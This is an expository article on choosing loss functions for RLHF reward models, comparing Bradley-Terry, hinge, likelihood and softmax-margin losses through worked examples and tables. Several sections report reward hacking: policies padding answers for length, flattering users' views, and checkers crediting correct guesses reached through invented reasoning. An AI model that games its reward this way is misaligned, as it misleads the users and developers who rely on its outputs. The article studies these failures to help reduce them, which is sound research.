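# Choosing a loss function for reward models, and how the choice affects exploitation by a policy

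## What a reward model is and how a policy uses it

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single score, r(x, y), to an output y given a prompt x. Developers of language models train reward models because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact, clarity or a sensible amount of detail, are hard to define in code, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from a finite set of these judgements and can then score any answer. A second model, the policy, produces the answers, and its developers use the scores to train it or filter its outputs so that high-scoring answers become more common.

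The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model before the third step is the reference policy. The second step uses a loss function, the quantity that training minimises, to fit the reward model. A bad choice of loss function is easy to miss because its effects on the policy show up only in the third step.

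### From preferences to scores

Developers usually train reward models on preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one, and each record contains the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected one. In some interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie option in Anthropic's early work, though Anthropic still reduced the ratings to a better-or-worse label before training. Annotators can also rank several outputs at once. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Developers can also create some pairs without an annotator, for example by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect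 one.

A preference pair records only that one output was preferred to another in a single comparison. It doesn't show whether the preferred output is good, since the two outputs may both be right or both be wrong.

Developers build a reward model from a language model that already follows instructions. The language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it ordinarily uses to predict the next token. To produce a score, developers add a small linear layer, called the scalar head, which multiplies the hidden state at the last token by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is the score for the whole prompt and output. Training adjusts the head and usually the network beneath it, commonly in a single pass over the data because further passes risk overfitting.

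The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and that i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Setting each strength equal to e raised to the power of the item's reward turns this into

P(y1 beats y2) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2),

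where r1 and r2 are the rewards of the two outputs and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters under which the annotators' recorded choices are most probable.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward for one prompt leaves the preference probabilities the same, because (r1 + c) − (r2 + c) = r1 − r2. The constant can be different for every prompt. Preference pairs therefore do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a score of 5 for an output on one prompt and 3 for an output on another does not show that the first output is better.

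The Bradley-Terry model also restricts the preferences a reward model can represent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) starts from a more general function, which gives a preference probability for every pair of outputs, and treats the Bradley-Terry form as an approximation to it. The approximation can fail when preferences are cyclic. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no assignment of one score to each output reproduces all three majorities.

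### Two ways a policy searches the scores

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights don't change. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward, or stretching the top of the range by a factor of a hundred, would not change which output is kept.

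Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

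(expected reward of outputs drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π puts much of its probability on outputs that π_ref would almost never produce. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so lowering β lets π move further from π_ref to increase reward.

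This objective has an exact solution, which Calandriello and colleagues give with the letter τ in place of β:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

The prompt x is fixed here, so the notation omits it. π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy gives to output y, π_ref(y) is the probability of that output before optimisation, and exp(r(y) / β) is a multiplier that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all outputs, usually written Z, turns the proportionality into an equality and makes the probabilities add up to one.

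A short calculation shows why this is the best policy. Call the policy in the formula π_opt. Taking logarithms gives log π_opt(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. Training therefore pushes π toward π_opt, but a real run gets only part of the way because it has limited time and a network of limited flexibility.

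For any two outputs a and b, the formula implies that the log of their odds under the new policy equals the log of their old odds plus (r(a) − r(b)) / β. A constant added to all rewards for the prompt again cancels, so the undetermined level of the scores does no harm. The reward scale, meaning the typical size of the differences, matters a lot because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so a loss function that changes their scale while preserving their order will affect the new policy but not best-of-n.

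An invented example with three possible outputs shows how strong the effect is.

| Output | Probability under π_ref | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 34% | 2% |
| B | 29% | 1 | 39% | 7% |
| C | 1% | 4 | 27% | 91% |

Output C is rare under the reference policy, but it makes up about a quarter of the trained policy's outputs at β = 1 and nearly all of them at β = 0.5. Best-of-n picks C whenever it is among the draws, which happens about 15% of the time with 16 draws and 63% of the time with 100. The developer wants this if C is a good answer that the reference policy seldom produced, but if the score of 4 is a mistake, both methods produce C more often because of that mistake.

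Some of the theory of loss functions comes from energy-based learning, which uses the opposite sign. An energy function E(x, y) is low for outputs that suit the prompt and high for those that do not, so E = −r. Raising the energy of a wrong answer therefore means lowering its reward, and the wrong answer with the lowest energy is the one with the highest reward. Substituting E = −r also turns exp(r/β) into exp(−E/β), the form physicists and energy-based modellers use for the probability of a state at temperature β. The reference policy multiplies this exponential, so including it makes the full energy −r(y) − β log π_ref(y). For equal reward, outputs that are rarer under the reference policy have higher energy.

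### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploitation

The reward model's score is a proxy for what the developer wants. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective and the training score as separate functions, and stress that nobody observes the true objective. Researchers instead use a gold reward, a score they trust more than the proxy and do not optimise. It may come from fresh human judgements or from a second reward model trained on separate data.

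Exploitation, or reward hacking, is a gain in proxy reward that comes from the reward model's errors rather than from better outputs. It can begin while gold reward is still rising, because a policy may improve in some respects while gaining undeserved reward in others. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for the more serious case in which the true objective gets worse as proxy reward rises. A policy is overoptimised once further optimisation raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts too, and the problem is that the proxy is inaccurate.

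Response length is a familiar example of exploitation. Lambert reports that in early RLHF systems, training on human preferences made responses longer on average while improving preference rankings only marginally. This probably happens because annotators often favour the longer of two answers, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes because it looks more thorough. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. The policy then pads its answers, because padding also raises the score and is easier to produce than insight. Wang and colleagues class this verbosity as exploitation of a surface feature, a trait that correlates with high scores in the training data but does not cause success at the task.

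A reward model's bias toward length is unusually easy to catch because words are easy to count. A bias toward flattering the user's opinions can come from the same preference data and is much harder to isolate.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with unit tests, an automatic checker can compute the reward in a few lines of code. According to Lambert, most set-ups in these domains do not use a learned reward model. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because rewards from checkers are less prone to overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues caution that a test of the final answer gives full credit to a correct guess preceded by invented reasoning. This weakness comes from what the checker measures, and because a fixed checker is not trained, there is no loss function to choose.

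Developers still use learned scores for answers that have no such test. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) credits reward models fitted to human preferences with making reinforcement learning work for open-ended writing, and lists training cost and reward hacking as their drawbacks. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses different scoring methods for different tasks. It uses exact matching where the answer is fixed, and runs code against test cases. Where a correct mathematical or scientific answer can take many forms, it uses a learned classifier to check whether the answer matches the reference solution. For search tasks, the developers train a Bradley-Terry reward model on preference pairs.

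*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open language model, uses a similar division. Rule-based checkers handle logic, instruction following and code. Tasks without a checkable answer go to a generative reward model, a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. The developers train it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one for scalar reward models. They also include a length penalty in its score, because policies can still exploit reward models by writing longer responses, a long-known problem, during reinforcement learning.

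Rubrics are the main alternative for open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers choose a preference loss for the judge if they train it on comparisons, as with Step 3.5 Flash, but not if they use an ordinary language model that follows instructions.

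In every case where someone did choose a loss, it acted only on the outputs in the training data. The policy responds to the scores of all the outputs it can produce, including many that no annotator read, and it responds most strongly to the highest scores. Reward models trained with two different losses could fit the same preference pairs equally well and still score other outputs differently, so the choice of loss may change what a policy can exploit.

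## Writing down the two kinds of loss

A loss for a reward model turns the rewards of the outputs for one prompt into a number, and training lowers the average of that number over all prompts. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) catalogued the losses researchers were using for such problems. The tutorial is older than reward models for language and uses energies, but replacing each energy with a negative reward turns its formulas into reward-model losses. Its "correct answer" becomes the preferred output, and its "incorrect answers" the competing outputs.

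The simplest loss in the catalogue, the energy loss, is −r(preferred). Minimising it raises the reward of the preferred output but does nothing to keep the other rewards low. LeCun and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained on 200 numbers and their squares. The network turned each number into one list of values and each proposed square into another, and the energy was the distance between the two lists. Under the energy loss, it learned to produce the same list for everything, so both right and wrong answers had an energy near zero. A usable loss for such a network therefore needs a second term that lowers the rewards of competing outputs. The other losses in the catalogue differ mainly in which outputs' rewards this term lowers and how strongly.

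### Losses that act on the strongest competitor

The perceptron loss compares the preferred output with the highest-scoring output of all:

(highest reward of any output) − r(preferred).

The preferred output is itself a candidate for the highest reward, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever no competing output scores higher, even if one ties. A reward model that gives every output a score of 0 therefore has a perceptron loss of zero on any dataset, although its scores are useless to a policy. In the tutorial's terms, the perceptron loss has a margin of zero. LeCun and colleagues add that this does not always make training fail, because flat solutions take up a small part of the space of possible weights and nothing drives training towards them.

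That reassurance is weaker for preference data, because annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one output to another, and let d be the reward for the majority's choice minus the reward for the other output. If d is positive, each judgement from the other 40% contributes a loss of d, so the average loss is 0.4d. If d is negative, the average is 0.6|d|. The average is lowest at d = 0, so training on these judgements does drive the two rewards together.

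The hinge loss adds a required lead, the margin m:

max(0, m − r(preferred) + r(strongest competitor)).

The strongest competitor is the competing output with the highest current reward, and finding it among all possible texts is a separate problem. The loss is zero when the preferred output's reward exceeds the strongest competitor's by at least m, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Equal rewards give a loss of m, so a flat reward surface no longer has zero loss. The margin m is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because a network that can multiply all its rewards by ten can meet a margin ten times as large without reordering any outputs. Support vector machines, the classifiers best known for using the hinge loss, combine it with a penalty on large weights, which limits this scaling.

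The log loss replaces the hinge's sharp corner with a curve:

log(1 + exp(r(strongest competitor) − r(preferred))).

LeCun and colleagues describe the log loss as a soft hinge with an infinite margin. Its slope shrinks as the correct output's lead over its strongest competitor grows, but never reaches zero, so a larger lead always lowers the loss a little. The name can be confusing because many authors use "log loss" for the likelihood loss, which involves every output, not only the correct one and its strongest competitor.

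The table gives the catalogue's main entries in terms of rewards, where p is the preferred output, s is the strongest competitor and y is any output.

| Loss | Formula | Competing outputs it lowers | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −r(p) | None | None |
| Perceptron | max r(y) − r(p) | The strongest, if it beats p | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − r(p) + r(s)) | The strongest | m |
| Log | log(1 + exp(r(s) − r(p))) | The strongest | Any positive value |
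| Minimum classification error | sigmoid(r(s) − r(p)) | The strongest | Any positive value |
| Square-square | r(p)² + max(0, m + r(s))² | The strongest | m |
| Likelihood | −r(p) + log Σ exp(r(y)) | All | Any positive value |

The last column is based on a sufficient condition for a loss to work on a single training example. The condition is that the network can produce at least one set of rewards in which the preferred output leads its strongest competitor by more than m, and that this set has a lower loss than every set in which it doesn't. Minimising the loss then puts the preferred output ahead by more than m. The condition doesn't restrict how the other rewards are arranged.

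Unlike the hinge, the minimum classification error loss levels off at 1 when the strongest competitor is far ahead, so a single mislabelled example can add only a limited amount to the total. The square-square loss also differs from the hinge, because it sets absolute levels, pulling the preferred output's reward towards 0 and pushing the strongest competitor's below −m. It suits only models whose rewards cannot exceed zero. A target of 0 is strange for preference data because it gives every prompt's preferred output the same ideal score, however good or bad that output is.

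### The likelihood loss and the two gradients

The likelihood loss starts by turning rewards into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(y)) over all outputs, including the preferred one.

Training then makes the preferred output as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of its probability:

−log P(preferred) = −r(preferred) + log Z.

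P(y) depends only on rewards, while the optimised policy also depends on the reference policy, so P(y) is not the probability that a policy produces y. A string of nonsense that no policy would write still counts in Z if the reward model scores it highly.

The gradient shows what each loss does to each reward. Training moves rewards in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a positive derivative means a downward push, and the size of the derivative is the force of that push. For the likelihood loss, the derivative of log Z with respect to the reward of one output k is exp(r(k)) / Z, which is P(k). The first term, −r(preferred), adds −1 for the preferred output only. The derivatives are therefore

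- P(k) for each competing output k,
- P(preferred) − 1 for the preferred output.

The gradient of the loss lowers the score of each competing output with a magnitude equal to that output's probability, and raises the score of the preferred output with a magnitude equal to one minus its probability.

If the preferred output leads the strongest competitor by more than m, every derivative of the hinge loss is zero. If it leads by less, the derivative is −1 for the preferred output, +1 for the strongest competitor and 0 for everything else, regardless of the size of the shortfall. The log loss also has nonzero derivatives only for these two outputs, but their magnitude is sigmoid(r(strongest competitor) − r(preferred)), which shrinks as the lead grows.

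These forces act on rewards, but training changes the weights of a network that computes all the rewards. The change in the weights is the sum, over outputs, of each force multiplied by the gradient of that output's reward with respect to the weights. A force on one output therefore also moves the rewards of similar outputs, and an output's reward can change even when no force acts on it.

The hinge and likelihood losses both push rewards up and down by equal total amounts, so neither affects the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) describes what this means for models that choose from a list of options, such as the queues for a customer's support request. Four bad options can receive the same scores as four good ones, apart from an added constant, so you can't tell from the scores that no option fits. Marín's model adds an empty answer whose score is always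 zero, and its training data include lists with the correct option removed. Most of the improvement came from training on these lists. A reward model trained only on comparisons has neither a zero point nor examples of this kind.

### One example under both losses

Suppose a prompt has five possible outputs and the hinge margin is 1. The preferred output, A, has a reward of 2.0, and the competing outputs, B to E, have the rewards shown below.

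| Output | Reward | A's lead | Hinge force | Likelihood force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 2.0 | – | 1 up | 0.527 up |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 down | 0.287 down |
| C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.213 down |
| D | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.024 down |
| E | −3.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.003 down |

B has the highest reward after A, so the hinge loss is 1 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. For the likelihood loss, the exponentials of the five rewards are 7.389, 4.482, 3.320, 0.368 and 0.050, which sum to 15.609. A's probability is 7.389 / 15.609, or about 47%, and the loss is −log 0.473, or about 0.748. The perceptron loss is zero because A has the highest reward.

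C also violates the margin, since A leads it by only 0.8, but the hinge loss exerts no force on it. This can be harmless. If the rewards moved freely in steps of 0.1 times the force, three steps would take A to 2.3 and B to 1.2. A would then lead both B and C by 1.1, and the hinge loss would be zero without having moved C. If A could not rise, B would fall until it was level with C, and the hinge loss would then start to push C down as well.

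Under the likelihood loss, C receives about three quarters as much force as B because its reward is only slightly lower. The loss also pushes D and E down, although A already leads them by far more than the margin. The force on each weak output is small, but it adds up when there are many. If a thousand outputs with a reward of −3 replaced E, the likelihood loss would rise to about 2.18, and those outputs would together receive a force of 0.762. The force on B would drop from 0.287 to 0.069. The hinge loss would still be 0.5, with all its downward force on B.

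Because the likelihood loss weights competitors in proportion to their probability, it concentrates on the strongest ones when a few outputs hold most of the probability, and does so much less when many mediocre outputs share it. A prompt has far too many possible answers to sum over, so how many of the mediocre ones enter the calculation depends on which outputs the developer includes in training.

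LeCun and colleagues view the hinge as one way around the difficulty of pushing on every output, since it pushes only on the strongest competitor. They note that reward differences can then no longer be read as log-odds between outputs, but say this doesn't matter for a model that only has to pick the best answer. That covers best-of-n, but not reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on the size of the reward differences.

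### Lower temperatures and pairs of outputs

The likelihood loss has a more general form with a temperature T, a positive number that divides the rewards inside the exponential:

−r(preferred) + T log Σ exp(r(y) / T).

T is a setting of the loss. It is separate from β, which belongs to the policy's objective, although both divide a reward. With T = 1, the loss is the likelihood loss above.

As T approaches zero, this loss becomes the perceptron loss. With N outputs, the sum Σ exp(r(y) / T) lies between its largest term and N times that term, so T log Σ exp(r(y) / T) lies between the highest reward and the highest reward plus T log N. The gap T log N vanishes as T approaches zero, so the loss approaches the highest reward minus r(preferred). In the five-output example, the loss falls from 0.748 at T = 1 to 0.226 at T = 0.5 and 0.0007 at T = 0.1, while the perceptron loss is 0. The limit has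 no margin, so lowering the temperature alone does not produce a hinge loss.

The other reduction comes from shrinking the set of outputs. With only a preferred and a rejected output, the likelihood loss at T = 1 is

−r(preferred) + log(exp(r(preferred)) + exp(r(rejected)))
= log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))
= −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative log-probability of the annotator's choice under the Bradley-Terry model. It is also the log loss, because the only rejected output is also the strongest competitor.

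Most reward-model training uses such pairs, in which the strongest competitor is the only one, so both losses act on the same two outputs. The losses then differ only in shape, as the next table shows for a margin of 1.

| Lead of the preferred output | Hinge loss | Hinge force | Bradley-Terry loss | Bradley-Terry force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 1 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
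| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

When the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, the two losses have gradients of almost equal size. They differ most around and beyond the margin. The size of the hinge gradient drops from 1 to 0 at the margin, while the Bradley-Terry gradient shrinks gradually and keeps widening the reward gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

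Splitting a longer ranking into pairs also changes what the hinge does. If the five outputs above were split into four pairs, each with A as the preferred output, the hinge losses would add up to 0.7, with a force of 1 on both B and C. The hinge would now act on C because C is the only competitor in its pair. The Bradley-Terry forces on B to E would be 0.378, 0.310, 0.047 and 0.007, each larger than under the full likelihood loss, because the competing outputs would no longer share one set of probabilities. A developer who replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a hinge on ordinary preference pairs is therefore not testing a loss that acts only on the strongest of many competitors.

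Theorists have compared the two shapes by how well a low loss guarantees a correct ranking. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) summarises the results for classification, where an error means choosing the wrong class. With the hinge, the excess error rate is at most proportional to the excess loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value. With the logistic shape of the Bradley-Terry loss, the bound is proportional to the square root of the excess loss. Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error rate of about 0.01 under the hinge and about 0.1 under the logistic loss. However, the jump in the hinge's slope weakens the guarantees on how quickly training converges.

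Mohri and Zhong propose a loss with both advantages. Like the hinge, it is a straight line for leads between −1 and 1, with smooth curves joined on either side. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it did 2.6% better than the usual likelihood loss when some of the labels were wrong. For preference pairs, the theoretical guarantee would cover how often the preferred output scores higher, but not the size of its lead, which also affects reinforcement learning.

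### Structured prediction and the losses in between

The contrast between using the strongest competitor and using all competitors is classically drawn in structured prediction, where one output consists of many linked parts, such as a label for every word in a sentence marking it as part of a person's name, part of a place name, or neither. The number of possible labellings grows exponentially with sentence length, so the choice between one competitor and all of them matters a great deal.

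Conditional random fields, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001, use the likelihood loss. Structured support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, come from *Support Vector Machine Learning for Interdependent and Structured Output Spaces*, where Tsochantaridis, Hofmann and colleagues extended support vector machines from single classes to linked outputs. Both methods normally compute a score as a weighted sum of features of the input and output, with learned weights. For each training example, a conditional random field moves the weights towards the features of the correct output and away from the probability-weighted average of the features of all outputs. A structured support vector machine also moves the weights towards the correct output's features, but away from the features of only the strongest competing output.

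Some of these models can be trained exactly because their score is a sum of small parts, each involving only a few neighbouring labels. When the parts form a chain or a tree, an algorithm can compute the sum over all labellings, or find the highest-scoring one, without listing them all. A language-model reward model computes its score from the whole text at once, so it has no such shortcut for computing the sum over all texts or finding the highest-scoring text.

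Structured support vector machines also allow a different margin for each competitor. Hazan, Schwing and colleagues (2012), in *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction*, write their loss as

max over y of (cost(y) + r(y)) − r(preferred),

where cost(y) measures how wrong y is and is zero for the preferred output. The ordinary hinge is the case in which every competitor costs m. Unequal costs can change which output the loss pushes. If B in the earlier example cost 0.5, C cost 2, and D and E cost 1, then C would have the highest total at 3.2. The loss would be 1.2, and all the downward force would fall on C, even though B has the higher reward. Annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred output is could supply such costs for a reward model.

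Adding the same cost to the temperature form of the likelihood loss gives a family that connects the two methods:

−r(preferred) + T log Σ exp((cost(y) + r(y)) / T).

Hazan and colleagues show that this becomes the structured hinge as T approaches zero. At T = 1 it is the likelihood loss with costs added to the rewards of the competing outputs. Gimpel and Smith (2010) call this version softmax-margin in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*. The family gives these results for the five outputs when every competitor has a cost of 1.

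| T | Loss | Up on A | Down on B | Down on C | Down on D | Down on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax-margin) | 1.392 | 0.751 | 0.410 | 0.304 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.520 | 0.285 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.994 | 0.946 | 0.047 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0 (hinge) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering T concentrates the force on B instead of spreading it across all the candidates. *Probability and Structure in Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides (Smith, 2012), also multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, so T and the weight together cover all the main losses. With the weight at zero, T = 1 gives the likelihood loss and T = 0 gives the perceptron loss. With a positive weight, T = 1 gives the softmax-margin loss and T = 0 gives the hinge loss.

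*A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) uses a simpler compromise, a weighted average of the likelihood loss and the hinge loss. In the five-output example, an equal mixture puts a force of about 0.644 on B and 0.106 on C. Unlike a low temperature, this mixture keeps some of the likelihood loss's force on every weak output while adding force on the strongest one.

Gimpel and Smith compared several of these losses on finding names of people, places and organisations in English news articles, using the same features for each. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true names found with the share of reported names that are correct. On the test data, softmax-margin scored 85.84, the likelihood loss 85.46, the hinge 85.28 and the perceptron 83.98. Softmax-margin beat each of the other three by a statistically significant margin, but the likelihood loss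 and the hinge were only 0.18 points apart. Smith likewise expected no large differences between conditional random fields, margin methods and the perceptron on supervised tasks. In the name-finding test, the model only had to rank the correct labelling first, and no policy was searching for outputs that the model had scored too highly.

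## Working out the reward surface each loss produces

The reward surface for a prompt is the set of rewards that a trained model gives to all possible outputs. The hinge and likelihood losses push these rewards up and down during training, and the final surface depends on where the pushes stop or balance.

### When the pushing stops

Suppose the two rewards in a preference pair start equal and change independently, each at a speed equal to the size of the loss gradient with respect to it. Under a hinge loss with a margin of 1, the preferred output's reward rises and the rejected output's reward falls at speed 1, so the gap between them reaches 1 at time 0.5, and both rewards stop changing. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each reward changes at speed 1 / (1 + e^d) when the gap is d, so the gap grows at twice that speed. Starting from d = 0, this gives d + e^d = 2t + 1, where t is the training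 time. The gap reaches 1 at about t = 1.4, 3 at t = 11, 5 at t = 76 and 10 at t = 11,000. Once the gap is large, each further unit takes almost three times as long as the one before.

When the preferred output has many competitors, the hinge loss is zero on every reward surface where the preferred output scores at least the margin above the highest-scoring competitor. The loss is therefore the same whether the competitors all score exactly one margin below the preferred output or are spread over a huge range below that point, in any order.

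The likelihood loss keeps lowering the rewards of bad outputs beyond that point, but it doesn't rank them by quality either. If annotators always prefer the same output, the loss lowers the highest-reward competitor fastest, so the competitors' rewards all fall and the gaps between them narrow. A reward model can learn which of two bad outputs is worse only from comparisons between bad outputs or by generalising from other prompts.

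LeCun and colleagues compared a margin loss with the likelihood loss on the task of learning Y = X², using the network that had collapsed under the energy loss. The margin loss was the square-square loss, which stops raising the strongest competitor's energy once it exceeds m. For the likelihood loss, they replaced the sum over all answers with a sum over 20 evenly spaced values of Y between −1 and 1. Both losses produced the right surface for the 200 training examples, with low energy along the curve and high energy elsewhere. The likelihood loss did so within 11 passes through the data, and the square-square loss within 34. The likelihood loss also produced a deeper minimum, because it keeps raising the energies of wrong answers. In terms of rewards, it placed the right answers further above the wrong ones.

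However, each likelihood step needed gradients at 20 points, compared with 2 for the square-square loss. The likelihood loss therefore took fewer passes (11 compared with 34) but more gradient computations per training example (220 compared with 68). These totals exclude the computation needed to find the strongest competitor, which only the square-square loss requires. Because the experiment used one number as input and one as output, it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about the size of the effect in a reward model for language.

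The tutorial also describes a network for which the choice of loss makes no difference. The network predicts a number from X, and the energy of an answer Y is the distance between Y and that prediction. The energy is then always a V with fixed slopes, so moving the bottom of the V to the right answer automatically raises the energy of every other answer. The energy, perceptron and likelihood losses would all produce the same surface. The reward surface of a model built on a language model has no fixed shape, so the loss and the data determine far more of it.

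### What a reward difference means

Preference data often contain disagreement, and disagreement stops the Bradley-Terry loss from widening a gap forever. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer output A to output B, and let d be A's reward minus B's. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

−p log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−d).

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − p. The loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = p, so the optimal reward difference is d = log(p / (1 − p)), the log of the odds that an annotator prefers A.

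For the hinge, the average loss is p max(0, m − d) + (1 − p) max(0, m + d). When d is between −m and m, its slope is 1 − 2p, which is negative if most annotators prefer A, so raising d lowers the loss. When d is above m, the slope is 1 − p, which is positive unless the annotators are unanimous. The loss is therefore lowest at d = m for every p between 50% and 100%. Squaring the hinge moves the minimum to d = m(2p − 1). The table uses a margin of m = 1.

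| Annotators who prefer A | Bradley-Terry difference | Hinge difference | Squared hinge difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.8 |

All three losses rank A above B, so best-of-n would make the same choice between them under each loss, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce different policies. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often, and β = 1. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the optimised policy produces A 55% of the time in the first row and 90% in the last, matching the annotators' votes. With hinge rewards, it produces A 73% of the time in both rows. At β = 0.1, the Bradley-Terry policy produces A 88% of the time in the first row, while the hinge policy produces it more than 99.9% of the time.

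Few datasets contain enough judgements of the same pair to estimate its log-odds directly. A reward model has to pool judgements from similar pairs, and a network flexible enough to treat every pair separately would not recover the log-odds.

### Prompts with several good answers

The hinge loss keeps the majority's order with two outputs but can lose it with three. Suppose annotators pick the best of three good answers, and 40% pick A, 30% B and 30% C. The likelihood loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, which puts A's reward log(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.29, above the other two.

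A hinge loss that compares the chosen response with its strongest competitor, using a margin of 1, is lowest when all three rewards are equal, where every judgement has a loss of 1. Raising A's reward by a small amount h lowers the loss by h on the 40% of judgements that chose A and raises it by h on the other 60%, so the average rises to 1 + 0.2h. Lowering A's reward by h adds h to the loss on the 40% and leaves the rest unchanged, because B and C are still each other's strongest competitor and their rewards are still equal. The hinge gives A a higher reward than the others only if more than half of the annotators choose it.

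A loss is consistent if minimizing its average also minimizes the error rate of the top-scoring answer. *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) proves that the strongest-competitor hinge is inconsistent when there are three classes, and that replacing the hinge with a smooth convex curve does not help. The problem is therefore taking the maximum over competitors, not the hinge's sharp corner. The result also covers the log loss on the strongest competitor, which has the same curved shape as the Bradley-Terry loss. The calculation above suggests why smoothing fails. Any smooth curve is nearly straight close to the point where the rewards are equal, so a small rise in A still adds more loss on 60% of the judgements than it removes on the other 40%.

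*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) expresses the same failure as a limit on any guarantee. When there are more than two classes and a convex loss compares the correct class only with its strongest competitor, any bound on the excess error rate must allow an excess of at least one half, however close the loss is to its minimum, which makes the bound useless.

The hinge loss also lets an output D that no annotator ever picks have the same reward as A, B and C. This is harder to tolerate than a tie among A, B and C alone, since those are all good answers. As long as D's reward is no higher than theirs, the strongest competitor in every judgement has the same reward as before D was added, so the average loss is still 1. The likelihood loss keeps pushing D's reward down, because D has a positive probability at any finite reward.

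An open-ended prompt has a great many acceptable answers, and more than half the annotators would rarely share the same first choice. When no answer has a majority, the strongest-competitor hinge produces a flat reward surface.

One repair, which Tewari and Bartlett found consistent even with a hinge shape, penalises every competing output whose score exceeds −1 and requires the scores to add up to zero. Like the likelihood loss, it works by pushing on all the competitors. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, proposed two other repairs, bounding the scores or truncating the hinge so that its loss cannot grow without limit. Zhong proved a guarantee for a truncated version that levels off at 1. In the three-answer example, equal rewards still give this truncated loss an average of 1. Putting A ahead by the full margin gives a loss of 0 on 40% of the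 judgements and 1 on the rest, averaging 0.6, so A now comes first. But the truncated loss is not convex, so gradient descent may get stuck before reaching its minimum.

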